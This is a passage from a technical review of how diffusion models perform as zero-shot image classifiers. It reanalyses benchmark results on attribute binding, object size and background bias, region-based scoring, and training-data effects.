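The relation swaps exchange verbs, adjectives or prepositions, as in "a person sits and a dog stands", so they are the closest thing in Winoground to a test of attribute binding. The 29.2% on these 233 examples is within sampling error of guessing, although Li and colleagues count it as a win. The 80.8% in the third row is 21 of only 26 examples. When Jeong and colleagues ran Winoground on five CLIP models in 2025, the small ViT-B/32 scored 81% on the same 26.

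In reruns, the diffusion classifier's overall lead ranged from two to seven points. Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, got 37.5% from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 30.3% from a smaller OpenCLIP model. Jeong and colleagues got 36% from Stable Diffusion 2.0, using only 30 timesteps per caption, and 34% from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Using so few timesteps may have lowered the diffusion classifier's score, since Krojer and colleagues' score fell to 32.3% when they cut the number of noise samples from 250 to 10.

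Winoground, too, tests more than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and that 12.5% contain unusual text, some of it barely grammatical. A model that binds attributes perfectly could therefore still do badly on part of the benchmark.

### Spheres and cubes

Clark and Jaini designed a cleaner test using simple rendered scenes of two objects with different shapes. Each scene had one right and one wrong caption, so guessing scores 50%. Each task had 1,000 examples.

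The control tasks only test whether the model can identify what is in the picture, for example whether it contains a sphere or a cylinder. In the pair tasks, the model chooses between captions that describe both objects, such as "a small sphere and a large cube" and "a large sphere and a small cube". In the single-attribute tasks, each caption describes one object, such as "a yellow sphere" or "a gray sphere" when the other object in the scene is gray.

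| Task | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: shape | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Control: colour | 96% | 85% | 94% |
| Pair: shape and colour | 100% | 85% | 54% |
| Pair: shape and size | 99% | 63% | 52% |
| Pair: colour and size | 86% | 59% | 48% |
| Pair: shape and position | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| Single: colour of a given shape | 73% | 59% | 53% |
| Single: shape of a given colour | 66% | 65% | 52% |
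| Ten other single-attribute tasks | 48–54% | 48–52% | 48–51% |

CLIP recognised the shapes and colours but could not tell which colour belonged to which shape. Imagen matched them perfectly when the captions described both objects, but did no better than chance on ten of the twelve single-attribute tasks. It would be odd to conclude that Imagen knows a sphere is yellow only when the caption also describes the other object.

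Clark and Jaini's explanation is that the score favours any caption that helps the denoiser with a large part of the image. When Imagen got the colour of a shape wrong, it often chose the colour of the larger object. If the grey cube fills more of the image than the yellow sphere, the word "gray" may help the denoiser more than "yellow", even in a caption that wrongly calls the sphere gray. In the pair tasks, both captions contain both colours, so neither has this advantage. The single-attribute results may therefore reflect the scoring rule more than what the denoiser has learned.

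Part of Imagen's lead may also come from T5, its text encoder. Clark and Jaini point out that Imagen drew specific colours and positions less accurately when its developers replaced T5 with CLIP's text encoder. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder and still scored 85% on shape and colour pairs, against CLIP's 54%, so the text encoder can't be the only reason diffusion models beat CLIP on these pairs.

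The result for colour has held up. On similar scenes, Krojer and colleagues measured 84.5% accuracy on pairs of colours for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 53.0% for a CLIP model. Jeong and colleagues measured 81% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and between 49% and 53% for their five CLIP models. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* also reports less systematic misbinding with diffusion classifiers than with OpenCLIP.

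Results for size vary much more between studies. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 52% on Clark and Jaini's shape and size pairs but 70% on the size pairs in Jeong and colleagues' study, where Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 61%. The two studies used separately rendered scenes, and details such as how much the objects differ in size probably affect the scores.

### Ten benchmarks instead of two

The early evidence came from a few tests, so Jeong and colleagues ran three versions of Stable Diffusion and the five CLIP models on ten benchmarks. They grouped 33 tasks into objects, attributes, positions and counting. The table shows a selection. For COLA and VisMin, a model must get both images of a pair right, as in Winoground, so guessing scores 25%.

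| Task | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | SD3-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (VisMin) | 9% | 19% | 13% | 44% |
| Relative position (SPEC) | 28% | 30% | 29% | 43% |
| Attributes (COLA) | 44% | 47% | 50% | 43% |
| Attributes (VisMin) | 82% | 73% | 70% | 57% |
| Objects (SugarCrepe) | 92% | 85% | 87% | 72% |
| Counting (SPEC) | 42% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

Diffusion classifiers did best on position, about as well as CLIP on the harder attribute tasks, and worse on objects and counting. The lead on position belongs mostly to SD3-m. The two older versions were close to guessing on many position tasks, and so were the CLIP models. (OpenCLIP's 9% on VisMin is below chance, presumably because it often prefers the same caption for both images.)

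SD3-m is the best image generator of the three, but it averaged 39% across the study, against 43% for the earlier versions. The average combines a large gain on position with large losses elsewhere, and it gives very small tasks the same weight as large ones. Scores on EQBench and MMVP move in steps of five and about seven points, so their tasks seem to have only 20 and 15 examples each.

Results on ARO, one of the ten benchmarks, fit poorly with the idea that denoisers read a caption as more than a bag of concepts. In two of its tasks, a model has to pick an image's real caption from among scrambled versions, and guessing scores 20%. Krojer and colleagues' diffusion classifier scored 23.5% on one and 33.2% on the other, while a CLIP model scored 52.0% and 58.8%. In Jeong and colleagues' runs, SD3-m scored 16% and 18%. ARO also has pairs such as "the man is wearing the shirt" and "the shirt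 is wearing the man", on which Krojer and colleagues' diffusion classifier scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. A model could do well on the scrambled captions just by preferring grammatical text, so they aren't a clean test of binding, but a denoiser that used word order carefully should still score higher than these did.

### Testing a model on its own pictures

It seems strange that a model could draw a scene correctly but fail to recognise a similar one. Earlier studies of this puzzle compared a model that generates images with a different model that recognises them. A diffusion classifier uses the same network for both tasks, so Jeong and colleagues built Self-Bench, a benchmark of images that the models themselves generated.

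They took prompts from GenEval, a test for image generators that covers single objects, pairs of objects, colours, colours assigned to two objects, positions and counting. Each of the three Stable Diffusion versions generated four pictures per prompt. Three people checked every picture, and the main analysis uses only those that all three approved as correct. These made up 32% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 37% from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 69% from SD3-m.

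Each model then had to pick the correct prompt for each picture from a list that included wrong ones. For a picture of "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", the wrong prompts replaced "left of" with "right of", "above" or "below". The most relevant task here is assigning colours to two objects, with up to 100 colour combinations to choose from. Each column in this table is a set of correct pictures from one generator.

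| Classifier | Drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 (18 pictures) | Drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.0 (36 pictures) | Drawn by SD3-m (252 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83% | 42% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 50% | 88% | 63% |
| SD3-m | 56% | 53% | 95% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 50% | 53% | 49% |

All three diffusion models did well on pictures they had generated themselves. On pictures from the other generators they did much worse, scoring only a little better than OpenCLIP and sometimes below it. OpenCLIP scored about 50% on every set of pictures, as one would expect from a model that recognises both colours but guesses which object has which.

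The pattern was similar for the other tasks. Across the six tasks, accuracy on other models' pictures was on average 17 points lower for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 21 for 2.0 and 32 for SD3-m. SD3-m's accuracy fell by 38 points on pairs of objects and about 40 on assigning colours. It fell even more on position, though the two older models drew very few correct pictures for that task.

### Does a model understand what it can draw?

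On images they had generated themselves, models that generated more accurately also tended to recognise more accurately. Jeong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between generation accuracy and recognition accuracy, based on 18 points, one for each of the three models on each of the six tasks. Some of the correlation probably reflects differences between the tasks rather than the models, since a single object is easier to generate and recognise than a spatial arrangement.

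There is also reason to doubt that recognising its own pictures tests a model's understanding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 400 pictures for the colour-assignment task, and the human checkers approved 18. Yet the model picked the original prompt for 56% of the 400, including at least 200 or so that the checkers rejected. Some of the rejected pictures may have been nearly right, since the checkers also rejected ambiguous ones, but OpenCLIP picked the original prompt for only 31% of the same 400.

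My guess is that a prompt leaves traces in a picture that the same denoiser can detect even when the picture doesn't show what the prompt describes. Jeong and colleagues also generated the pictures with strong guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect and may make such traces clearer. They argue that the classifiers aren't simply recovering the prompt, because accuracy was higher on the approved pictures. That result shows that the content matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the traces.

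The results on other models' pictures are therefore better evidence of understanding. A person who can tell a red dog and a yellow cat from a yellow dog and a red cat can do so in a photo, a cartoon or a blurry print. SD3-m matched attributes to objects correctly in 95% of its own pictures but only about half of other models' pictures. Its grasp of binding seems closely tied to the kind of picture it produces, at least when measured by denoising error.

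### Is the domain gap to blame?

Jeong and colleagues attribute SD3-m's low scores partly to the domain gap. SD3-m's pictures have a recognisable style, with glossy, well-centred objects in high resolution, and most benchmark images look very different. The steep fall in its scores on other models' pictures supports this explanation, as does their finding that learned timestep weights tended to help SD3-m more on benchmarks further from its own style.

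But a difference in style should also lower the two older models' accuracy, and it barely did. They identified pairs of objects in 88% and 92% of SD3-m's pictures, about as well as in their own, while SD3-m scored only 57% and 63% on theirs. OpenCLIP scored 95% and 99% on the older models' pictures, so they weren't too poor to recognise. SD3-m is therefore unusually sensitive to unfamiliar pictures, and the difference in style alone doesn't explain why.

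The researchers also tried to close the domain gap by training a new "word" to stand for the style of a benchmark's images and adding "in the style of" that word to every caption. SD3-m's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 29.3% on the spatial task WhatsUp A, where random guessing would get 25%, and fell from 59.1% to 57.1% on binding colours in rendered scenes. These results may only mean that the method captured the style badly. But learned timestep weights nearly solved the colour-binding task without changing the images or captions, so if the domain gap hurt accuracy there, it must have done so by making some timesteps misleading.

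The domain gap is probably one cause of SD3-m's poor results, but not the only one, and we can't tell from Self-Bench how much of the 39% the gap accounts for. Training on real photographs in many styles and then repeating the test would be more informative, but far more expensive.

### Better generators, worse matching

SD3-m was not the first newer model to score below its predecessors. Krojer and colleagues found steady progress from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 on most of their matching tasks, and they expected it to continue with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor that generates better images. But XL scored below 2.1 on everything except three ARO subtasks, and below 1.5 on most tasks.

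They found no bug in their code, but noticed that Stable Diffusion XL gave its top candidates exactly the same score far more often than 2.1 did. Jeong and colleagues later warned that 16-bit arithmetic can produce identical errors for different captions, and they compute the final distances at higher precision to avoid this. Rounding might explain some of the ties, though I know of no test of this on Stable Diffusion XL.

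Krojer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that generating a picture and editing one are different skills. Diffusion classification is closer to editing because it starts from an existing picture. A generator could become better at composing scenes from pure noise while relying less on the caption once part of a picture is there. They leave open whether this makes matching too narrow a test of a generator or a good way to expose flaws that other tests miss.

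Their other experiment suggests that the two abilities are still connected. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 109,000 captioned photos, training it to remove noise well under the right caption and less well under a wrong one, such as "goats keep watch on a herd of men" for a photo of men watching goats. Its score on Winoground rose from 37.5% to 39.5%, and its average on rendered scenes rose from 67.9% to 73.3%. The pictures it generated also seemed to match their prompts better. In 208 blind comparisons using difficult prompts, one of the researchers preferred the fine-tuned model's picture 60 times and the original's 33 times, with 115 ties.

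The wrong captions may have contributed little to the improvement. A model fine-tuned on the same photos without them lost to the full version 38 to 50, a difference that is not statistically significant. Better captions in training may improve both drawing and matching on their own.

*DIFFCZSL* (2026) trains a CLIP-based classifier to recognise combinations of attributes and objects, using features from inside a diffusion model as extra training targets. It first projects these features into CLIP's embedding space. The finished classifier still compares embeddings, so it needs less computation than running a denoiser for every caption.

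## What errors come from adding up reconstruction error over the whole image?

Summing the denoising error over every position in the image or latent probably biased Imagen towards the colour of the larger object, and it can cause other mistakes too. A region that fills half of the picture supplies half of the terms in the sum, even if it has nothing to do with the label.

The likelihood itself has this form. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, write the evidence that a caption y provides about an image x as an integral over λ, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio:

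log p(x | y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂(x_λ)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, y)‖² ] dλ

The first squared error is the denoiser's error without the caption, and the second is its error with the caption. The equation is exact for an ideal denoiser. Each squared error is a sum over positions, so the evidence is too. A position adds to the evidence if the caption improves the prediction there and subtracts if the caption worsens it.

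All labels share the same noise, so positions where the label doesn't change the denoiser's prediction add the same error to every label's total and don't affect the comparison. A large background can cause mistakes only when the label changes the predictions there, but even a tiny change can matter when it covers thousands of positions.

The numbers in this example are invented. A photo shows a small cat on a wide lawn, and the candidate labels are "cat" and "rabbit". The cat covers 200 of the latent's 4,096 positions.

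| Region | Positions | Error under "cat" | Error under "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 200 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Lawn | 3,896 | 981.8 | 974.0 |
| Whole image | 4,096 | 1,031.8 | 1,028.0 |

On the animal, the right label lowers the error by 0.02 per position. On the lawn, the wrong label, "rabbit", lowers it by only 0.002 per position, but the lawn is almost 20 times as large, so the total error is 3.8 units lower for "rabbit".

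More noise samples would help only if the difference on the lawn is random. If it varied around zero with a standard deviation of 6 units, averaging 25 samples would cut that to 1.2, well below the 4 units that the animal contributes. But if "rabbit" consistently helps the denoiser predict grass, because rabbits in the training photos often sat on it, the 7.8 units remain after any number of samples. The classifier is then using real evidence, since grass does make a rabbit more likely if people mostly photograph rabbits on grass, but that evidence is misleading in this photo.

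Clark and Jaini suspected that Imagen's colour mistakes arose at high noise levels, when little of the picture remains. In their control tasks, Imagen's shape mistakes were mostly confusions between small cylinders and small cubes. It also sometimes accepted a colour that wasn't in the scene because an object had a similar one, such as blue when there was a large cyan object.

### When the largest object misleads

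*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* introduces ASOB-Bench, which tests three kinds of error: mismatched attributes, over-reliance on object size and word order, and over-reliance on the background. The paper compares Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which uses the same text encoder.

The size test uses 12,780 samples from ComCo, a dataset of scenes with two to five objects, one of them clearly larger than the rest. The model compares the right caption with a wrong one that changes a single object. In the easy version, the right caption names the largest object first, and the wrong caption changes that object. In the hard version, the right caption names the largest object last, and the wrong caption changes a smaller one.

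| Model | Easy version | Hard version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.3% | 58.5% | 36.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 22.9 |

Stable Diffusion does little better than chance on the hard version, if guessing between the two captions scores 50%. OpenCLIP also loses 23 points, even though it doesn't add up reconstruction errors, so the scoring rule is unlikely to explain all of Stable Diffusion's drop.

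The researchers made heatmaps of the reconstruction error by running one denoising step under a caption, decoding the result into pixels and measuring how far each pixel was from the original. In one hard scene, the error was concentrated on the small object that the wrong caption had changed, as it should be. But a large fork elsewhere also had some error, and the researchers argue that this was enough to make the wrong caption competitive.

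The fork could affect which caption the classifier chooses only if its error differed between the two captions, and a heatmap for one caption can't show that. A map of the difference between the two captions' errors, like the position-by-position evidence in Kong and colleagues' formula, would test this better.

The researchers also conclude that object size, not word order, causes the gap. With correct captions, the largest object's share of the error was nearly the same whether the caption named it first or last. This is reasonable evidence about the error, but the hard version changes both word order and the size of the altered object. Measuring accuracy while varying one at a time would show how much each contributes.

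### When the background changes

The background test uses ImageNet-B, a set of ImageNet photos in which the object stays the same and the background changes. One version has a background generated from the object's class name, and another has one generated from a caption by BLIP, an image-captioning model. Two more have backgrounds with conflicting colours or textures. The researchers added a version with no background. They used 525 images per version, from the 20 classes with the best image quality.

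| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Generated from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colours | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting textures | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| None | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting colours and textures lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 14.7 and 19.1 points, respectively. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by 5.5 and 7.4 points according to the paper's table, although the summary gives about 2. Stable Diffusion's drops were therefore about two and a half times as large as OpenCLIP's, rather than the seven to ten times implied by the summary.

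Even that comparison depends on the scale, because OpenCLIP starts with far fewer errors. Measured by the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one), the two models are about equally sensitive to misleading backgrounds. Conflicting colours divide these odds by 3.2 for Stable Diffusion and 3.4 for OpenCLIP, and conflicting textures divide them by 4.1 and 4.3 respectively.

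Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP differ more clearly when the background is removed, which lowers Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 10 points and OpenCLIP's by less than half a point. A background generated from the class name raises Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 5.5 points, so surroundings that suit the label help it. However, an object with no background looks unlike most web photos, and some of the 10-point loss may come from this domain gap instead of a missing clue.

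The researchers also compared the error on the object with the error on the background at each timestep. Whenever there was a background, it had more error than the object. The ratio of object error to background error was about 0.4 to 0.5 with ordinary backgrounds and 0.25 to 0.35 with conflicting ones. They treat this as proof that the background dominates the decision. But the background usually covers more of the picture, which alone could produce a low ratio if these are total errors. Like the heatmaps, the ratio also includes error that is equal under every label and so has no effect on the choice.

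Diffusion classifiers did well on misleading textures, but those results are hard to compare with the results for conflicting backgrounds because the texture tests changed the object's own surface. A classifier could ignore an object's texture and still rely on its surroundings.

### Concept association bias

When asked for the colour of a red strawberry pictured with a yellow banana, a model that treats the caption as a set of unconnected concepts may prefer "a yellow strawberry". "Strawberry" already implies red, and "yellow" accounts for the banana, which the caption doesn't otherwise mention. Researchers call this *concept association bias*.

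ASOB-Bench measures it in scenes with two objects, using captions such as "a red strawberry and another object". The bias score is

(share of answers with the other object's attribute − share of right answers + 1) / 2

A score of 1 means that the model always gives the strawberry the banana's colour, 0 means that it is always right, and 0.5 means that it makes each choice half the time. The table's results for unnatural colours come from generated images of fruit such as orange strawberries and purple bananas.

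| Attribute | Right, Stable Diffusion 2 | Right, OpenCLIP | Bias, Stable Diffusion 2 | Bias, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colours | 21.2% | 11.2% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Unnatural colours | 61.5% | 61.9% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Parts (a leafy tree) | 11.2% | 9.5% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Material (a wooden chair) | 7.9% | 25.9% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Shape (a square table) | 55.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Size (a big elephant) | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
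| Temperature (a hot coffee) | 48.7% | 25.8% | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Stable Diffusion has the lower bias score in all seven rows. In the researchers' table, it was right 7.9% of the time on materials, compared with 25.9% for OpenCLIP, and the two were level on unnatural colours. These figures contradict the researchers' claim that Stable Diffusion was more often right in every category, which they take as confirmation that it makes fewer binding mistakes and isn't just worse at recognising things.

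A model can also get a low bias score by giving answers that match neither object. On materials, Stable Diffusion gave the right answer 7.9% of the time and the other object's material 15.6% of the time, so more than three quarters of its answers matched neither. When shown a single object, it recognised the material only 36.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% for OpenCLIP.

For shape, size and temperature, the shares of right answers and of answers giving the other object's attribute add up to 100%, so each question was effectively a choice between two options. With 600 scenes per category, Stable Diffusion's scores of 53.3% and 48.7% are within sampling error of guessing, and its 55.4% on shape is only slightly better. OpenCLIP scored well below 50% on all three, so it systematically chose the other object's attribute. Stable Diffusion doesn't show this bias, but its results are mostly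 close to chance and so give little evidence that it binds attributes correctly.

The bias score also depends on the wording of the captions. Across 12 wordings tested on natural colours, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, a wider spread than the gap between the two models in the table.

### Where the error and the attention go

In a picture of an orange carrot and a purple eggplant, the error was concentrated on the eggplant, although the captions asked about the carrot. This happened whether the caption gave the carrot's colour, the eggplant's colour or a colour found in neither object. In images with unnatural colours, the error moved to the carrot. The researchers conclude that the misbinding comes from learned associations between objects and their usual colours, which fits the much lower bias scores on unnatural colours.

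They also measured this at each timestep. On natural images, the eggplant's error began to exceed the carrot's at around timestep 600, and the gap grew towards 800. For the binding tests, they used only timesteps 800 to 999, a range taken from Jeong and colleagues' work on attributes. They note that the range that improves accuracy also makes misbinding worse.

Cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image draws on a given word, suggested a different cause. The word "carrot" was linked mainly to the eggplant when the caption was "a purple carrot", but to the carrot when it was "an orange carrot". This time the pattern was nearly the same for natural and unnatural colours, so it can't depend on the usual colour of carrots. The researchers see it as a feature of how cross-attention works.

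Attention maps can mislead, though. Kong and colleagues removed single words from captions while editing photos and found that removing a word could have no effect even when attention strongly linked that word to an object. For a photo of a woman in a hospital, removing "bed" changed nothing, presumably because the rest of the caption already implied a bed.

A more direct test is to run all the denoising steps and examine the resulting picture. This was done for a scene with a table and a round clock. With the caption "a square table and another object", square forms appeared on the clock, while the table stayed much the same. With no shape in the caption, the clock kept its form. This is good evidence that the word "square" can affect the wrong object, but it comes from a single scene.

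### The same tests on Stable Diffusion 3

The researchers repeated some of the tests on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer and flow matching instead of a U-Net trained to predict noise.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour bias score | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Size test, easy version | 95.3% | 75.6% |
| Size test, hard version | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| Original backgrounds | 91.4% | 42.1% |
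| Conflicting textures | 72.4% | 26.7% |

All three problems appear in both models, so they aren't specific to one architecture. But Stable Diffusion 3 classified only 42.1% of the unaltered photos correctly, which suggests that most of its mistakes have another cause, such as the timestep weights, to which it is very sensitive. The replication also has no discriminative baseline with matching text encoders. It supports the view that these biases are common among diffusion classifiers, but it doesn't establish how large they would be if Stable Diffusion 3 classified well.

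### Would scoring by region help?

In the invented example, leaving the lawn out of the sum gives "cat" a lower error than "rabbit", 50 against 54. Averaging the error within each region and weighting the two regions equally also gives "cat" the lower error, 0.251 against 0.260. Both methods require knowing the regions, which are hard to find without labelled data.

According to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, a 2024 method called MDC combines the diffusion model's cross-attention and self-attention maps into a soft mask, so that errors on the object count more than errors elsewhere. It adds a second score that compares the structure of the original image with that of the attention map, to capture differences in shape and size. The survey doesn't report how much the method improves accuracy. *DiFiC* (2024) uses a similar mask with a hard edge between object and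 background, but it groups images without labels, so it doesn't test whether masking makes a diffusion classifier more accurate.

Attention maps locate objects imperfectly. When Kong and colleagues used them to outline objects in photos, the overlap with the true outline (shared area divided by combined area) was about 35% on average. Marking the whole image as the object scored 15%. Combining attention with their position-by-position evidence raised the overlap to 43%. If the word "carrot" directs attention to the eggplant, a mask built from that word would select the wrong object.

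Any mask should also be the same for every label. If each label had its own, a label could have the lowest error just because its mask covered a part of the image that is easy to reconstruct, and the shared noise would no longer cancel when comparing labels.

Masking the background error would also discard useful evidence. Kong and colleagues point out that a vapour trail can help identify an aeroplane, and Stable Diffusion did better on ImageNet-B when the background suited the class. But masking the error loses less information than deleting the background, since the denoiser would still receive the surroundings as input and could use them when it predicts the object.

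Wang and Chen's method changes the noise instead of the score, aiming to damage the object more than the background. On Pets, with 16 labelled images per class, training only the small network that adjusts the noise to each image improved accuracy, and adding the learned noise field improved it further. They also used CLIP to measure how well the noised images still matched their class names. The match was worse with the learned noise than with random noise on all four datasets they tried. The learned noise therefore seems to destroy more information about the class, but this result doesn't show that the damage falls on the object.

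Another option is to change what the score measures. Kong and colleagues propose scoring a caption by how much it changes the denoiser's prediction:

½ ∫ E‖ε̂(x_λ) − ε̂(x_λ, y)‖² dλ

For an ideal denoiser, this agrees with the likelihood-based score on average over matching image-caption pairs, and it varies less because the true noise no longer appears in the formula. They tested it with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on ARO, the benchmark of rearranged captions where plain denoising error did badly.

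| Method | Attributes | Relations | Scrambled captions, COCO | Scrambled captions, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 64.6% | 51.4% | 32.8% | 40.5% |
| Denoising error | 62.9% | 50.0% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| Change in prediction | 72.0% | 69.1% | 40.1% | 49.3% |

Changing the score raised accuracy on relations by 19 points with the same diffusion model, which shows that the choice of score can hide much of what a denoiser has learned. However, with the new score, the diffusion model was more accurate than OpenCLIP on "wearing" (84% against 45%) but less accurate on "beneath" (50% against 90%).

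The new score is never negative, so a caption that changes the prediction a lot gets a high score even if it makes the prediction worse. This could matter more in ordinary classification than in ARO, where the wrong captions are often nonsense and may affect the denoiser less than sensible ones. The score also still adds up the changes over the whole image, so large regions would probably keep their advantage.

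*Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) matches images to captions using Stable Diffusion's cross-attention scores instead of reconstruction error. These scores compare the model's representations of the image and the text, but they depend on the same attention that linked "carrot" to an eggplant. Nobody seems to have tested these alternatives on ComCo or ImageNet-B, where a score that handled regions better should narrow the gaps between the easy and hard versions.

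## What errors come from the training data and the prompts?

Even with a perfect scoring rule, a diffusion classifier can still make errors if its training data included few images of the kind being classified, or if the prompt describes the label badly. Stable Diffusion's developers chose training images that would teach it to generate large, attractive pictures, but most classifier test sets contain other kinds of images.

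### Training images chosen for their looks

Li and colleagues estimated how many test images would have passed the filters behind Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data. An image had to measure at least 512×512 pixels, score at least 4.5 on an automatic rating of its looks, and be rated at most 10% likely to be unsafe for work. Only 3.4% of ImageNet's test images and none of CIFAR-10's would have passed all three filters. The last column shows how far Stable Diffusion 2.0 trailed OpenCLIP ViT-H/14.

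| Dataset | Large enough | Passes the other two filters | Passes all three | Points behind OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 98.6% | 95.6% | 94.4% | 15.9 |
| Food-101 | 61.5% | 90.5% | 56.3% | 15.0 |
| ObjectNet | 98.8% | 20.3% | 20.2% | 25.8 |
| ImageNet | 4.5% | 82.5% | 3.4% | 15.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 1.1% | 89.1% | 0.9% | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 8.8 |
| STL-10 | 0.0% | 30.6% | 0.0% | 2.9 |

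Li and colleagues expect that a less selective training set would improve the classifier significantly. The table gives this idea little support. If the filters were the main problem, Stable Diffusion should trail OpenCLIP most on the datasets they would reject, but the gap is 16 points on Aircraft, where 94% of images would pass, and only 3 points on STL-10, where none would. (STL-10 is an easy dataset, so there is less room for a gap.)

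The 3.4% figure may also overstate the mismatch. Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained for 550,000 steps at 256×256 pixels, then for 850,000 steps at 512×512 on images at least that large. If the size filter applied only to the later stage, as this description suggests, 82.5% of ImageNet's test images would have qualified for the earlier stage.

Training Stable Diffusion on large images may have made it worse at classifying small ones. From version 1.1 to 1.5, its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 51.7% to 59.6%. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, whose images are tiny, accuracy peaked at version 1.3, then fell by two points on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on STL-10.

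### What happens when the photos shrink

Clark and Jaini tested the effect of image size by shrinking ImageNet photos before Stable Diffusion 1.4 classified them. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 34.6% with 64×64 photos and to 15.5% with 32×32.

Imagen and CLIP still scored about 63% on ImageNet with photos shrunk to 64×64, so most of Stable Diffusion's 27-point loss must come from the model rather than from the detail lost in shrinking. Clark and Jaini suspect the cause is that the model was trained only on high-resolution images. The autoencoder may also contribute, since it has to compress a blurry enlargement of the small photo.

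CLIP's training included low-resolution images. Clark and Jaini point out that adding them to Stable Diffusion's training could make it generate blurry pictures. A developer who wants sharp pictures therefore has a reason to leave out low-resolution images, even though a good classifier needs them.

### Distinctions the model cannot draw

A model may also never have learned the difference between two labels. Li and colleagues turned photos of pets into noise under various captions and had Stable Diffusion 2.0 regenerate each photo from that noise. With the right breed name, the regenerated animal tended to keep the breed's features, such as a Bengal cat's stripes. But for a photo of a Birman cat, the names "Birman" and "Ragdoll" gave nearly the same picture, and the classifier wrongly labeled the cat a Ragdoll.

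Fine-tuning on 175 photos of the two breeds raised accuracy on them from 45% to 85%, though the classifier was then no longer zero-shot. The training lowered the denoising error for prompts with the right breed name and raised it for prompts with the wrong one, so some of the improvement may come from discriminative learning.

### Common and rare images

Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, argue that diffusion classifiers are biased towards common kinds of image because training minimises the average denoising error, which common images dominate. To test this, they used a nearest-neighbour estimate of density to pick two groups of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, "majority" images with many close neighbours and "minority" images with few. Here "minority" means visually unusual, and does not refer to the people in a picture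 or the frequency of a label.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 classified 79.2% of the majority images correctly and 73.1% of the minority images. The six-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but unusual images may be harder for every classifier, and the comparison didn't include a discriminative model to test this. Both figures are also below the model's 85.4% on CIFAR-10 as a whole, so the two tests probably used different settings.

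Their remedy, MiPO, trains the model to generate unusual pictures, in the hope that it will then recognise them better. It uses reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 captions and needs no new images:

1. Generate a group of pictures from the same caption and the same starting noise, with random variation along the way.
2. Add heavy noise to each picture, about 90% of the way to the last timestep. Have the original model estimate the clean picture in a single pass, and use the distance between the estimate and the picture as the reward.
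3. Subtract the group's average reward from each picture's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that the denoising steps behind above-average pictures become more likely.

If four pictures of a duck earned rewards of 10, 12, 14 and 20 (invented numbers), the third step would turn them into −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training would then push the model towards pictures like the last one. MiPO changes only a small set of added weights, and only the first 40% of the generation steps, which determine the coarse structure.

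| Dataset | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With MiPO | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | With MiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 57.7% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet-Tiny | 46.5% | 47.3% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Caltech | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| SUN09 | 64.7% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

Accuracy rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The paper's headline claim is a gain of up to 3.8 points, which matches the result on ImageNet-Tiny with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but accuracy on SUN09 rose by 4.5 points.

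The results on these five datasets overstate how much MiPO helps. Caltech and SUN09 belong to a collection of four datasets called VLCS. On the other two, MiPO lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy, from 62.9% to 55.3% on LabelMe and from 81.8% to 76.8% on VOC2007. Average accuracy across all four fell by nearly two points. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to images with several objects and to inconsistent labels. They may be right, but many photos people want to classify contain several objects.

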